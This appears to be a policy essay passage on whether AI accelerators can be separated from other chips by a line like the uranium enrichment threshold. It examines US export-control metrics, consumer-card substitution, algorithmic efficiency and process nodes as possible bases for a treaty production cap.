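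Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries may export nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield would similarly limit exports of "state-of-the-art" data-centre AI chips, and of the most advanced equipment for making them, to states that follow an international agency's rules on AI. The limits would mostly not apply to small-scale or non-AI computing.

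This control applies to trade and would not limit how many chips a factory makes. It defines the controlled chips by comparison with the best ones of the day. Belfield sees rapid improvement as an advantage, because a country cannot get around the controls by stockpiling chips that will be out of date within a few years. That makes sense if the aim is to keep unsafe developers away from the frontier. But the relative definition would be a flaw in a cap on total computing capacity, because last year's accelerators still work and a large number of them could do a great deal of training.

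Sastry and colleagues, who include Belfield, compare the two technologies in a different way. In their appendix on the uranium analogy, training corresponds to enrichment, a chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The trained model corresponds to low or highly enriched uranium, depending on whether it falls below or above some level of capability. They acknowledge several limits to the analogy. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect at a border, and capable models have a wider range of uses than enriched uranium. A model is also easy to copy, so someone who obtains its parameters can skip the training.

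Their version seems more accurate than the one in the LessWrong post, and it changes what being able to recognise accelerators would achieve. Like a centrifuge, an accelerator can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. An inspector who identifies one doesn't know whether its owner will run an existing model or train a prohibited one. This is why the MIRI draft includes continuous checks on how people use the chips, and would even let inspectors slow the connections between them. A cap on the number of accelerators could still work as caps on centrifuges have. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restricted the country to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges, in addition to limiting the enrichment level. A cap on accelerators would resemble that restriction more than the 20 percent line. Inspectors would need to reliably tell accelerators from other chips, but wouldn't have to judge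 which accelerators were dangerous.

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Critics objected that its chip controls would amount to mass surveillance. Scott Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that AI chips are very different from consumer hardware. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device can't contain one. Price can reassure laptop owners, but it would be a poor way for a treaty to identify AI chips, because it depends on demand and on NVIDIA's profit margin.

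Alexander's better argument is about scale. Small chips lose much of their value when combined, because their connections are slow and their memory is limited. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could organise in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, however, Plan A suggests considering a cap with tradable permits, or a redesign of the chips so that they could not train AI. The redesign has a precedent in the research reactors that engineers converted to run on low-enriched fuel, where a civilian product also had to change to stay on the permitted side of the line.

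## The view that no line exists because computing power is general and adds up

Some people think that no definition or redesign would give chips a line like the one at 20 percent enrichment. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology make a similar argument in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They object to governing AI on the nuclear model in general, but their three reasons also apply to a production cap.

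Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that governments can prevent others from getting. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power, and they doubt that anyone can control it for long. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips to China. They also expect the dominance of TSMC, ASML and NVIDIA to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up.

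This contrast is weaker than it looks. Natural uranium is fairly common, and enriched uranium is scarce mostly because enrichment is difficult. Advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason, and their supply chain may be even more concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, restricts dual-use goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Governments can control an input even if it has no natural threshold, so the other two reasons matter more to whether a line exists.

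AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while almost any business might use AI. Electricity is useful for nearly everything, but uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and power stations, so inspectors can follow the uranium as far as the reactor and ignore what people do with the electricity. A chip is itself general-purpose, so an inspector who wanted to stop only the dangerous uses would have to look at what users were doing, which would considerably reduce those users' privacy.

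Horowitz and Kahn also think that the strategic value of AI is continuous, while that of nuclear weapons is binary, because a state either has the bomb or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. They see AI as more like engines or electricity, which become more valuable as they improve. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but call the concept unproven. The difference affects how a cap would work, because computing power has no known equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity.

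### Shared factories and dual-use chips

People who deny that a line exists often combine three different claims. They say that the same factories make permitted and capped chips, the same chip can do permitted and prohibited work, and many permitted chips can replace one capped chip.

The claim about factories is also true of uranium, so it doesn't show that chips lack a line. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that there are "hard lines" between civilian and military nuclear technology that AI lacks. They say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium from spent fuel have no peaceful purpose, but the United States exported weapon-grade fuel for civilian research reactors, and France extracts plutonium to make fuel for its power stations. The division they describe is clearest in a country that buys reactor fuel instead of enriching uranium itself.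 The 20 percent line works even though the same centrifuges can serve either purpose, so a line for chips could also work if the same factory made both kinds, as long as the finished chips were different enough.

The claim about dual-use chips is a better objection. Klyman and Piliero give the example of an AI system that helps scientists make new drug compounds and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. No class of AI chip is safe the way ordinary reactor fuel is.

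A production cap, however, would limit good and bad uses alike, as the cap on Iran's centrifuges did. It would be expensive because hospitals, laboratories and businesses would have to compete for a limited number of accelerators. That expense is a reason to set the cap higher or to have no cap, but negotiators could still define what an accelerator is.

### Many slow chips in place of a fast one

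Substitution is the most serious of the three problems. Uranium enriched to less than about 5 percent cannot explode in any amount, but chips have no comparable minimum speed. Enough slow chips connected together can do the same calculations as a few fast ones.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, used this argument against US export controls in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called AI a "parallel computing problem" and said that China, with its abundant electricity, could "gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm". He also rejected the comparison with enriched uranium as "lousy".

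NVIDIA wants to sell chips in China, so Huang had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Patel also pointed out that if Chinese companies can manage just as well with slower chips, it is hard to see why they want NVIDIA's. But Patel, who was arguing for the controls, did not claim that there was a threshold either. Patel thought any extra computing power helps, because a developer can train a better model or run more copies of it. Even if that is right, a cap would still reduce the total, though the chips left outside the cap would not be harmless.

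Current products give an idea of the exchange rate. Rubin, NVIDIA's latest accelerator, performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on dense matrices, according to NVIDIA. The company's top gaming card has a rating of 3,352 trillion on NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page. That rating is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, so the dense rate is half as high, 1,676 trillion. To match 1,000 Rubins, a buyer would need

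1,000 × 35,000 / 1,676 ≈ 20,900 cards.

| | 1,000 Rubins | 20,900 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 288 terabytes | 669 terabytes |
| Total memory bandwidth | 19,200 terabytes per second | 37,500 terabytes per second |
| Power for the chips or cards alone | 1.8 megawatts | 12 megawatts |

The power figures assume 575 watts for each card and roughly 1.8 kilowatts for each Rubin, the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. Cooling and supporting equipment would add to both.

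The cost of the cards depends heavily on the date. At the launch price of $2,000, which Gizmodo reports, they would have cost about $42 million. By mid-September 2026, third-party sellers were asking $6,500 to $9,500 each, according to *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* (Tom's Hardware), for a total of $136 million to $199 million. Even at $6,500 each, the cards would be cheaper only if one Rubin cost more than about $136,000.

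These figures are less favourable to gaming cards than older ones. When IAPS studied the question, high-end consumer cards offered about three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money as data-centre chips. IAPS expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and five times in 2035. Peak speed is a cruder measure than training speed, but a ratio of 21 to 1 in 2026 suggests that the gap is growing much faster than IAPS expected.

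The cards have more total memory and memory bandwidth than the Rubins. But each card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, and the cards exchange data much more slowly, so they would reach a smaller share of their peak speed in a large training run.

Running a finished model is easier to divide up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte. Four Rubins could hold that much, and 32 RTX 5090s could barely hold it. At $6,500 each, the 5090s would cost about $208,000. Each additional copy of the model could run on another 32 cards, since separate copies hardly need to communicate.

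### How better algorithms move a fixed line

The number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls each year, which would weaken a fixed line between chips as well as the MIRI draft's 16-H100 limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a simple way to measure this fall. Among models with similar capability, researchers pick out each one that needed less computation to train than any earlier model. If they find at least three, they fit a trend line through them, and its slope gives the yearly reduction.

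Barnett cites estimates of that saving ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold per year. Suppose that either 1,000 Rubins or 20,900 gaming cards could train a certain model today. With a 3-fold yearly saving, about 7,000 cards would be enough after one year and about 800 after three. With a 60-fold saving, about 350 would be enough after one year and about 6 after two.

At the higher rate, the 16-H100 limit would quickly become ineffective. To give the same protection after one year, it would have to fall to about a quarter of an H100, which is less than a single RTX 5090, a card with about 0.4 of an H100's total processing performance. Barnett, who works at MIRI, accepts that if one consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would probably no longer be able to control AI by controlling computing power.

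Small clusters may benefit less from the savings than these calculations assume. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes account for 88 percent of the gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs, so a developer with a few hundred gaming cards would gain less from them than one with a large data centre. But the estimates involve a good deal of extrapolation, and they stop in 2023.

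A cap on hardware would do little to stop the research itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than 8 H100s.

How much this weakens a cap depends on the cap's purpose. If governments want to keep everyone below some dangerous level of capability, a fixed cap becomes less effective every year. It remains more effective if they mainly want to slow down the largest developers, who would need more chips to get ahead even with better algorithms.

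### Making evasion slow, costly and visible

Defenders of a line can reply that it doesn't have to make evasion impossible. The uranium line gives other governments time to respond, even though it can be evaded. Horowitz and Kahn concede that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up.

This reply is convincing for the largest training runs. Replacing 100,000 Rubins would take about 2.1 million RTX 5090s. The cards would draw 1.2 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and cost at least $13.6 billion at September's prices. Both NVIDIA and the electricity supplier would notice demand of that size. Even 20,900 cards might be hard to find, since Tom's Hardware reported that US online retailers' own stock almost ran out in less than a week that month.

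IAPS thought that a well-funded Chinese effort might collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer cards over ten years, but expected them to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. No one has shown that scattered hardware can do the work of a large data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer cards.

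Smaller projects would be much harder to detect, because plenty of ordinary data centres use 12 megawatts and a group of 32 cards would fit in a small room. Governments might also fail to find some existing accelerators. AI Futures Project's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could track down 98.5 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. If the missing 1.5 percent were chips of average speed, they would amount to 300,000 H100-equivalents. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about three hours if they were together in one data centre and ran at half their peak speed.

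Gathering the chips in one place would be conspicuous, and training would be slower if the owner kept them apart. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, but it would eventually cover gaming cards.

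## The view that a line must be set by rule and revised: US export thresholds

Some people accept that AI accelerators and gaming cards differ only by degree, but still think a government can draw a line between them. It can pick a number on a scale such as total processing performance (TPP), admit that the number is a convention, and change it when chips change, much as legislators do with tax brackets. The main test of this idea is US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, has used thresholds to restrict sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau promised to keep reviewing "control parameters that over time may need to be reevaluated".

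The government had done this before with ordinary computers. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), the same agency under an older name, nearly doubled one limit for general-purpose microprocessors, from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Four years later the government replaced the formula for calculating computer performance. The old formula counted operations on short numbers, and by then even cheap processors had special units for these, mainly for sound and video. It therefore overstated some computers' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

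### October 2022: speed and links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first AI chip thresholds. It restricted a chip only if it scored 4,800 or more on a forerunner of TPP and could exchange data with chips other than its memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials seem to have set these thresholds to cover NVIDIA's A100, the company's flagship from 2020, which scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

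Because a chip had to meet both conditions, NVIDIA could avoid the rule by changing one specification. About a month later it announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with the same limit. Both kept their full speed for AI arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

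Companies told the Bureau that "operations", a term in the 2022 rule, had no agreed meaning in the industry. The rule also set the bit length by the longest number going into or out of an operation. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so a strict reading could quadruple a chip's score. In 2023 the Bureau switched to TPP, which counts only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

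### October 2023: performance density

The Bureau had concluded by then that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. It dropped the condition on links, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences on speed alone. This created a new risk, because a buyer could combine many smaller chips that each scored less than 4,800. To prevent that, the Bureau added a second measure:

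performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

The A100's performance density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that fabs generally use at 16 nm and below. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

For chips that companies design or market for data centres, the 2023 thresholds work as follows:

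| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice |

Advance notice gives officials 25 days to decide whether to block the sale.

If NVIDIA had split the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and an area of 275 square millimetres. Performance density would still be about 6.0, so each chip would need a licence. Performance density is the closest thing in the export rules to uranium enrichment, because both are concentrations that stay the same when a chip design or a quantity of uranium is divided into smaller pieces.

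The comparison fails for very small chips, because the Bureau ignores density when TPP is below 1,600. An 81-square-millimetre die with the H100's density of 19.5 would have a TPP of about 1,580 and need neither a licence nor notice. Ten of them would match an H100 in speed and use about as much silicon. The design would be awkward, because the ten chips would have to exchange data that a single chip moves internally. But the Bureau can't remove the exemption for small chips without extending the rule to more ordinary electronics.

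NVIDIA announced its next chips for China, including the H20, in November 2023, the month the new thresholds took effect. The H20 is an H100 with much of its computing capacity disabled. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its die is still 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. The H20 was therefore exempt even from the requirement to give notice.

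This was still a much larger concession than the A800. NVIDIA had to give up 85 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, and the slower chip took up as much of a wafer as the H100 did. A density threshold can make chips below the line expensive to produce, which would be useful in a production cap.

### Memory, and a higher line for China

In December 2024 the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chip thresholds applied to finished processors, so they did little to stop Chinese firms from importing memory for their own accelerators. The new threshold covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area, which includes all the HBM then in production. Because it applies to memory sold separately, it didn't by itself stop sales of the H20, which has faster memory than the H100.

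The H20's status then changed twice in 2025 without any change to the chip. In April the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the chip. In August the Bureau approved sales on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. Meanwhile NVIDIA had started work on another chip for China that used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

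In January 2026 the government loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a licence to sell these chips to China, but officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The Bureau names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the new limit is close to the performance of an existing product, as the first one was.

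By then the H200 was no longer the best chip available. American buyers had moved on to NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, which exceeded both limits. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that cumulative American purchases of H200s had largely levelled off. The government could therefore let China buy chips it had treated as too dangerous to export and still keep a lead.

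The January rule also makes it harder to design a chip to fall just under the threshold. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and an independent laboratory has to test samples before export. The total computing power of a model's exports to China can't exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American users in the same model, so a version made only for China would have a quota of zero.

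The quota would allow 850,000 H200s for China if, as CNAS assumes, NVIDIA had sold 2 million, 85 percent of them in the United States. Adding AMD's chip brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice what CNAS expects Chinese fabs to produce in 2026.

The table compares seven chips with the successive thresholds. Rubin's density is calculated assuming two dies of the largest size a lithography machine can print.

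| Chip | TPP | Links, GB/s | Density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 2022 line | 2023 line | 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Over | Over | Under |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Under | Over | Under |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | 3,350 | Over | Over | Under |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 19.5 | 3,350 | Under | Over | Under |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Under | Under | Under |
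| H200 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | 4,800 | Over | Over | Under |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 3,600 | about 80 | 19,200 | Over | Over | Over |

"Under" in the last column means only that the chip meets the two technical limits. The A800 and H800, for instance, could still fail the other conditions.

### From chips to customers

Most other recent changes concern who receives or uses the chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the total computing power that companies could send to many countries. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary whose ultimate parent is based in China. Officials disagreed about whether the earlier rules had left a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI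 Chip Loophole* (2026).

The latest revision took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with significant amounts of computing power, because those companies can rent it abroad without importing a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there may pass chips on, and tightens the rules for fabs and packaging plants.

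The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. That rule had created the yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP per recipient, so the allowance presumably no longer applies. The Bureau's summary of the November changes mentions no new speed threshold.

These revisions make the chip thresholds look less complete than the uranium line. The exemption for recommender systems depends entirely on how a customer uses the hardware, which no measurement of the chip could show.

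### Gaming cards and the data-centre test

In 2022 the Bureau didn't need a special rule for gaming cards. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, but it exchanged data with other chips far too slowly to meet the rule's condition on transfer speed. When the Bureau dropped that condition to cover the A800 and H800, gaming cards lost this protection too.

The Bureau replaced it with a test of whether the seller designs or markets the chip for data centres. If the seller does neither and the chip's TPP is below 4,800, the thresholds don't apply, however high the density. Under the 2023 rule, a gaming card at 4,800 or above needed only advance notice for export to China. The Bureau said it wanted to avoid restricting more and more consumer chips as they became faster.

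Whether a chip needs an export licence can depend on how it is marketed, as two NVIDIA products show. The L4, a data-centre card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, use the same die design, AD104, which measures about 295 square millimetres. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, and NVIDIA needs a licence to sell it in China. The RTX 4070 Ti has a higher TPP, about 2,570, and a density of 8.7, but NVIDIA can sell it there freely because it's a gaming product. If NVIDIA marketed the same card for data centres, it would need a licence.

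TPP matters again above 4,800. NVIDIA made a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

The rule needs the data-centre test because TPP and density alone can't separate accelerators from consumer chips. The Bureau seems to have recognised this. In 2023 it asked the public for finer technical parameters that would cover only chips of concern for training large AI systems, and for a more specific definition of a chip that is "not designed or marketed" for data centres.

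The test may be good enough for exports, but a production cap would give companies more reason to disguise accelerators as other products. Treaty inspectors could check sales contracts and where the cards end up, but they would then be classifying customers, and only after the chips had left the factory.

### Server processors cross the line

Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run websites, databases and office software, have also started to exceed the thresholds, though they are less closely related to accelerators than gaming cards are. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server CPUs appeared to require advance notice for export to China. Tesla's D1 chip and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor might need a full licence.

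The Bureau probably didn't intend the AI chip thresholds to cover CPUs. It left CPUs out of its list of examples for those controls but included them in the list for a much broader anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time. The thresholds still apply to any chip that exceeds them.

CPUs are crossing the line because designers have added matrix units to them. Sending work to a separate accelerator takes time and complicates the software, so some customers would rather run AI models on the CPU. The South Korean cloud provider Naver, for example, is replacing NVIDIA's chips with Xeons for some AI applications. CSET believes customers use CPUs mainly for inference, not training.

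A CPU's score can also depend on which speed an exporter puts into the formula. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each able to perform 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. All its cores can run at 2.9 billion cycles per second under favourable conditions, but the guaranteed base speed is 1.9 billion:

64 × 2,048 × 2.9 billion = 380 trillion operations per second, so TPP = 380 × 8 = 3,040

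64 × 2,048 × 1.9 billion = 249 trillion operations per second, so TPP = 249 × 8 = 1,990

The CPU's two dies have a total area of about 1,526 square millimetres. Its density is 2.0 at the higher speed, which means the exporter has to give notice, and 1.3 at the lower speed, which leaves the CPU free of the controls. The Bureau's instruction to use the highest theoretical rate supports using the higher speed, as CSET did where it could. But CSET also asked for official guidance, because makers rarely publish this kind of figure for CPUs.

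CSET expected more CPUs to exceed the threshold as they improved. By the same method, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, released in 2024, would have a TPP of about 6,700, well above 4,800 and higher than the A100's.

The Bureau could exempt CPUs, but this would give China more chips for running AI models and free some of its accelerators for training. If the Bureau keeps the controls on CPUs, CSET expects Intel and AMD to disable the matrix units in versions for China. Intel has disabled a similar feature before, first in the software that controls the processor and later physically in the chip. CSET also warns that restrictions could push Chinese buyers towards domestic CPUs, a serious matter for Intel, which made 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China.

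A production cap would make this choice harder. Counting server CPUs would use up part of the AI quota on chips that mostly do other work, but exempting them would give designers a reason to put ever larger matrix units in CPUs. A rule could count only the share of a CPU's speed that comes from its matrix units, but inspectors would still have to decide whether a processor with very large matrix units was a CPU.

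### Can a line that moves do the same job?

The US thresholds have had an effect despite these problems. CNAS reports that Chinese AI companies call the shortage of advanced chips the critical bottleneck to their progress. The 2023 revision required a licence to sell the A800 and H800 to China, and the H20 was far slower than those chips.

The thresholds also share more of the uranium line's five properties than their critics might expect. TPP measures a real property of chips, even if nothing special happens at 4,800. Officials chose 4,800 and 21,000 to suit particular chips, much as Hafstad chose 20 percent to suit research reactors. NVIDIA designed the H20 to score just under 2,400, and reactor designers have similarly moved close to 20 percent.

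Civilian products fit below the line less well. Phones and most PCs are safely under it, but whether gaming cards are depends on the data-centre test, and server CPUs are crossing it. Chips are fairly easy to measure where only TPP matters, although the Bureau's formula uses the highest rate the maker advertises. A company that already makes the faster chip can cross the line with little work, since the H20 and the H100 use the same basic design.

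The threshold's biggest weakness is that the set of chips above it keeps changing. The figure has stayed at 4,800 since 2022. NVIDIA's 2020 flagship, the A100, exceeded it by 4 percent, while the 2026 flagship, Rubin, has a TPP 29 times the threshold. That is growth of about 74 percent a year, partly because newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers. Gaming cards have improved more slowly, but the RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, a third higher than the A100's. Some consumer cards therefore now exceed a threshold that once only the best data-centre chips did.

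Negotiators who wanted to protect ordinary electronics would have to keep raising such a line, while better algorithms would give them a reason to lower it. The uranium line faces neither pressure, because reactors don't need higher enrichment every year to stay competitive and the material doesn't change.

Export controls can avoid this conflict because their aim is relative, like that of Belfield's proposed trade limits. The government could raise the threshold in January 2026 and still keep China behind, whereas raising a cap on total computing power would weaken its protection. The American experience therefore supports using a revisable line to slow a competitor more than it supports using one to limit everybody.

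Revising a rule also takes time, while NVIDIA can often bring a new chip to market quickly by disabling parts of an existing design. The A800 appeared about a month after the first rule, and the Bureau took almost a year to restrict it. The H20 needed no export license for about 17 months. A cap could reduce this problem by requiring companies to obtain a classification before they start production, and the 2026 requirement that a chip already be on sale in the United States has a similar effect.

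A government that can easily and frequently revise its own line would also have trouble convincing a treaty partner that the line was a commitment. CNAS describes the January rule as "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint", because the administration can change it or approve faster chips whenever it wants. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* notes that no law prevented the government from extending the policy to Blackwell and Rubin.

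### The home market

US export rules allow NVIDIA to sell its fastest chips in the United States, so if officials misclassify a chip, its maker loses only some foreign sales. A production cap would also limit sales in the United States.

A cap would make the incentive to design around the line much stronger. The A800 and H20 were versions of existing chips for one restricted market. NVIDIA and its competitors might respond to a cap by redesigning their main products so that as many as possible fell outside the quota. They could spread the cost of a new design over worldwide sales, and the largest AI developers would want to buy the redesigned chips.

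A treaty threshold would also be harder to change than a US export rule. The Bureau issued the 2022 and 2023 thresholds as interim final rules, which let it impose them first and take comments afterwards. It put the January 2026 rule into effect without a public comment period. Under a treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to any change, and each would know which of its own companies stood to lose. They could agree in advance on a schedule or formula for revisions, or give the job to a technical body. But they would first have to settle whether the line should rise to accommodate faster consumer chips or fall as algorithms improve.

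## Whether process node or EUV lithography separates AI accelerators

A threshold based on chip speed needs constant revision because chips keep getting faster. Negotiators could try to avoid this by basing the threshold on how chips are made, using either the process node or the use of EUV lithography. This would work well if ordinary electronics used coarser nodes than accelerators do, and if nobody could make a good accelerator at those nodes.

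### What a node name means

Node names once roughly indicated transistor size, but companies now use them mainly to label generations. On TSMC's 5 nm process, the closest wires are about 28 nm apart from centre to centre. Samsung and Intel use their own names, which don't match TSMC's exactly. A treaty would therefore have to define its node threshold by physical measurements.

Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes that, for logic chips, US export rules tie the term "16/14 nanometer node" to a white paper from the engineering association IEEE. For memory chips, the government set a limit in 2022 at an 18 nm "half-pitch", but the Chinese company Changxin Memory reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall outside it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December 2024 officials replaced the half-pitch limit with measurements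 from an industry roadmap, including a memory cell area of less than 0.0019 square micrometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised that figure to 0.0026 the next month because the roadmap described a theoretical model, and the cells in real chips of that generation were larger.

### What EUV does, and how fabs manage without it

A lithography machine projects a pattern with light, and the wavelength limits how close together it can print lines:

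closest spacing = 2 × k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on how well the fab controls the process. It can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.28 is realistic. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a spacing of about 80 nm. Most EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 23 nm. EUV light is hard to work with. The machine generates it by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and because air and glass absorb it, the light must travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors.

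The closest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart, half the smallest spacing a DUV machine can print in one exposure. Fabs can reach that spacing by patterning the same layer more than once. They can split the pattern between two masks, and the second exposure prints lines in the gaps left by the first. They can also print guide lines 80 nm apart, deposit a thin film on both sides of each guide and remove the guides. This leaves two strips of film for every guide, so the spacing falls to 40 nm. Repeating the process reduces it to 20 nm, less than the wire spacing on a 5 nm chip.

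Each repetition adds rounds of deposition and etching, and the fab has to align the patterns to within a few nanometres. Wafers take longer to finish and collect more defects. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any is

share of good dies = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

| Die | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1 cm² | 90 percent | 61 percent |
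| H100, 8.14 cm² | 44 percent | 2 percent |

The defect rates here are illustrative, and NVIDIA can sell many imperfect H100s by switching off the faulty blocks. But a fab without EUV has a bigger disadvantage with large accelerators than with phone processors, so a threshold set at EUV would have some physical basis.

### Phones and PCs use the same nodes

Demand for TSMC's 3 nm process came mainly from phones and PCs when it started earning revenue in 2023, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). The main accelerator families are moving to it only in 2026.

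| Kind of product | Chip | Process | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Samsung Exynos 2600 | Samsung 2 nm | Yes |
| Phone | Apple A19 | TSMC 3 nm | Yes |
| PC | Apple M5, Intel Arrow Lake | TSMC 3 nm | Yes |
| Gaming card | NVIDIA RTX 5090 | TSMC 5 nm class | Yes |
| Console | Sony PlayStation 5 | TSMC 7 nm, later 6 nm | Later versions only |
| Console | Nintendo Switch 2 | Samsung 8 nm | No |
| Car | NVIDIA Thor, for driver assistance | TSMC 5 nm class | Yes |
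| Car | Typical microcontroller | 28 or 40 nm | No |
| Server processor | NVIDIA Vera | TSMC 3 nm | Yes |
| Accelerator | AMD MI400 | TSMC 2 nm and 3 nm | Yes |
| Accelerator | NVIDIA Rubin, Google TPU v7, Amazon Trainium3 | TSMC 3 nm | Yes |
| Accelerator | NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell | TSMC 5 nm class | Yes |
| Accelerator | NVIDIA A100 | TSMC 7 nm | No |
| Accelerator | Huawei Ascend 910C | SMIC 7 nm | No |

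No process node cutoff in the table separates accelerators from the other products. A limit at 3 nm would cover iPhones and leave out the H100. A limit at 7 nm would cover all the accelerators listed, but also the PlayStation 5 and most new phones and laptops. EUV doesn't separate accelerators either, because the large memory makers also use it for the ordinary memory in phones and PCs.

### Accelerators without EUV

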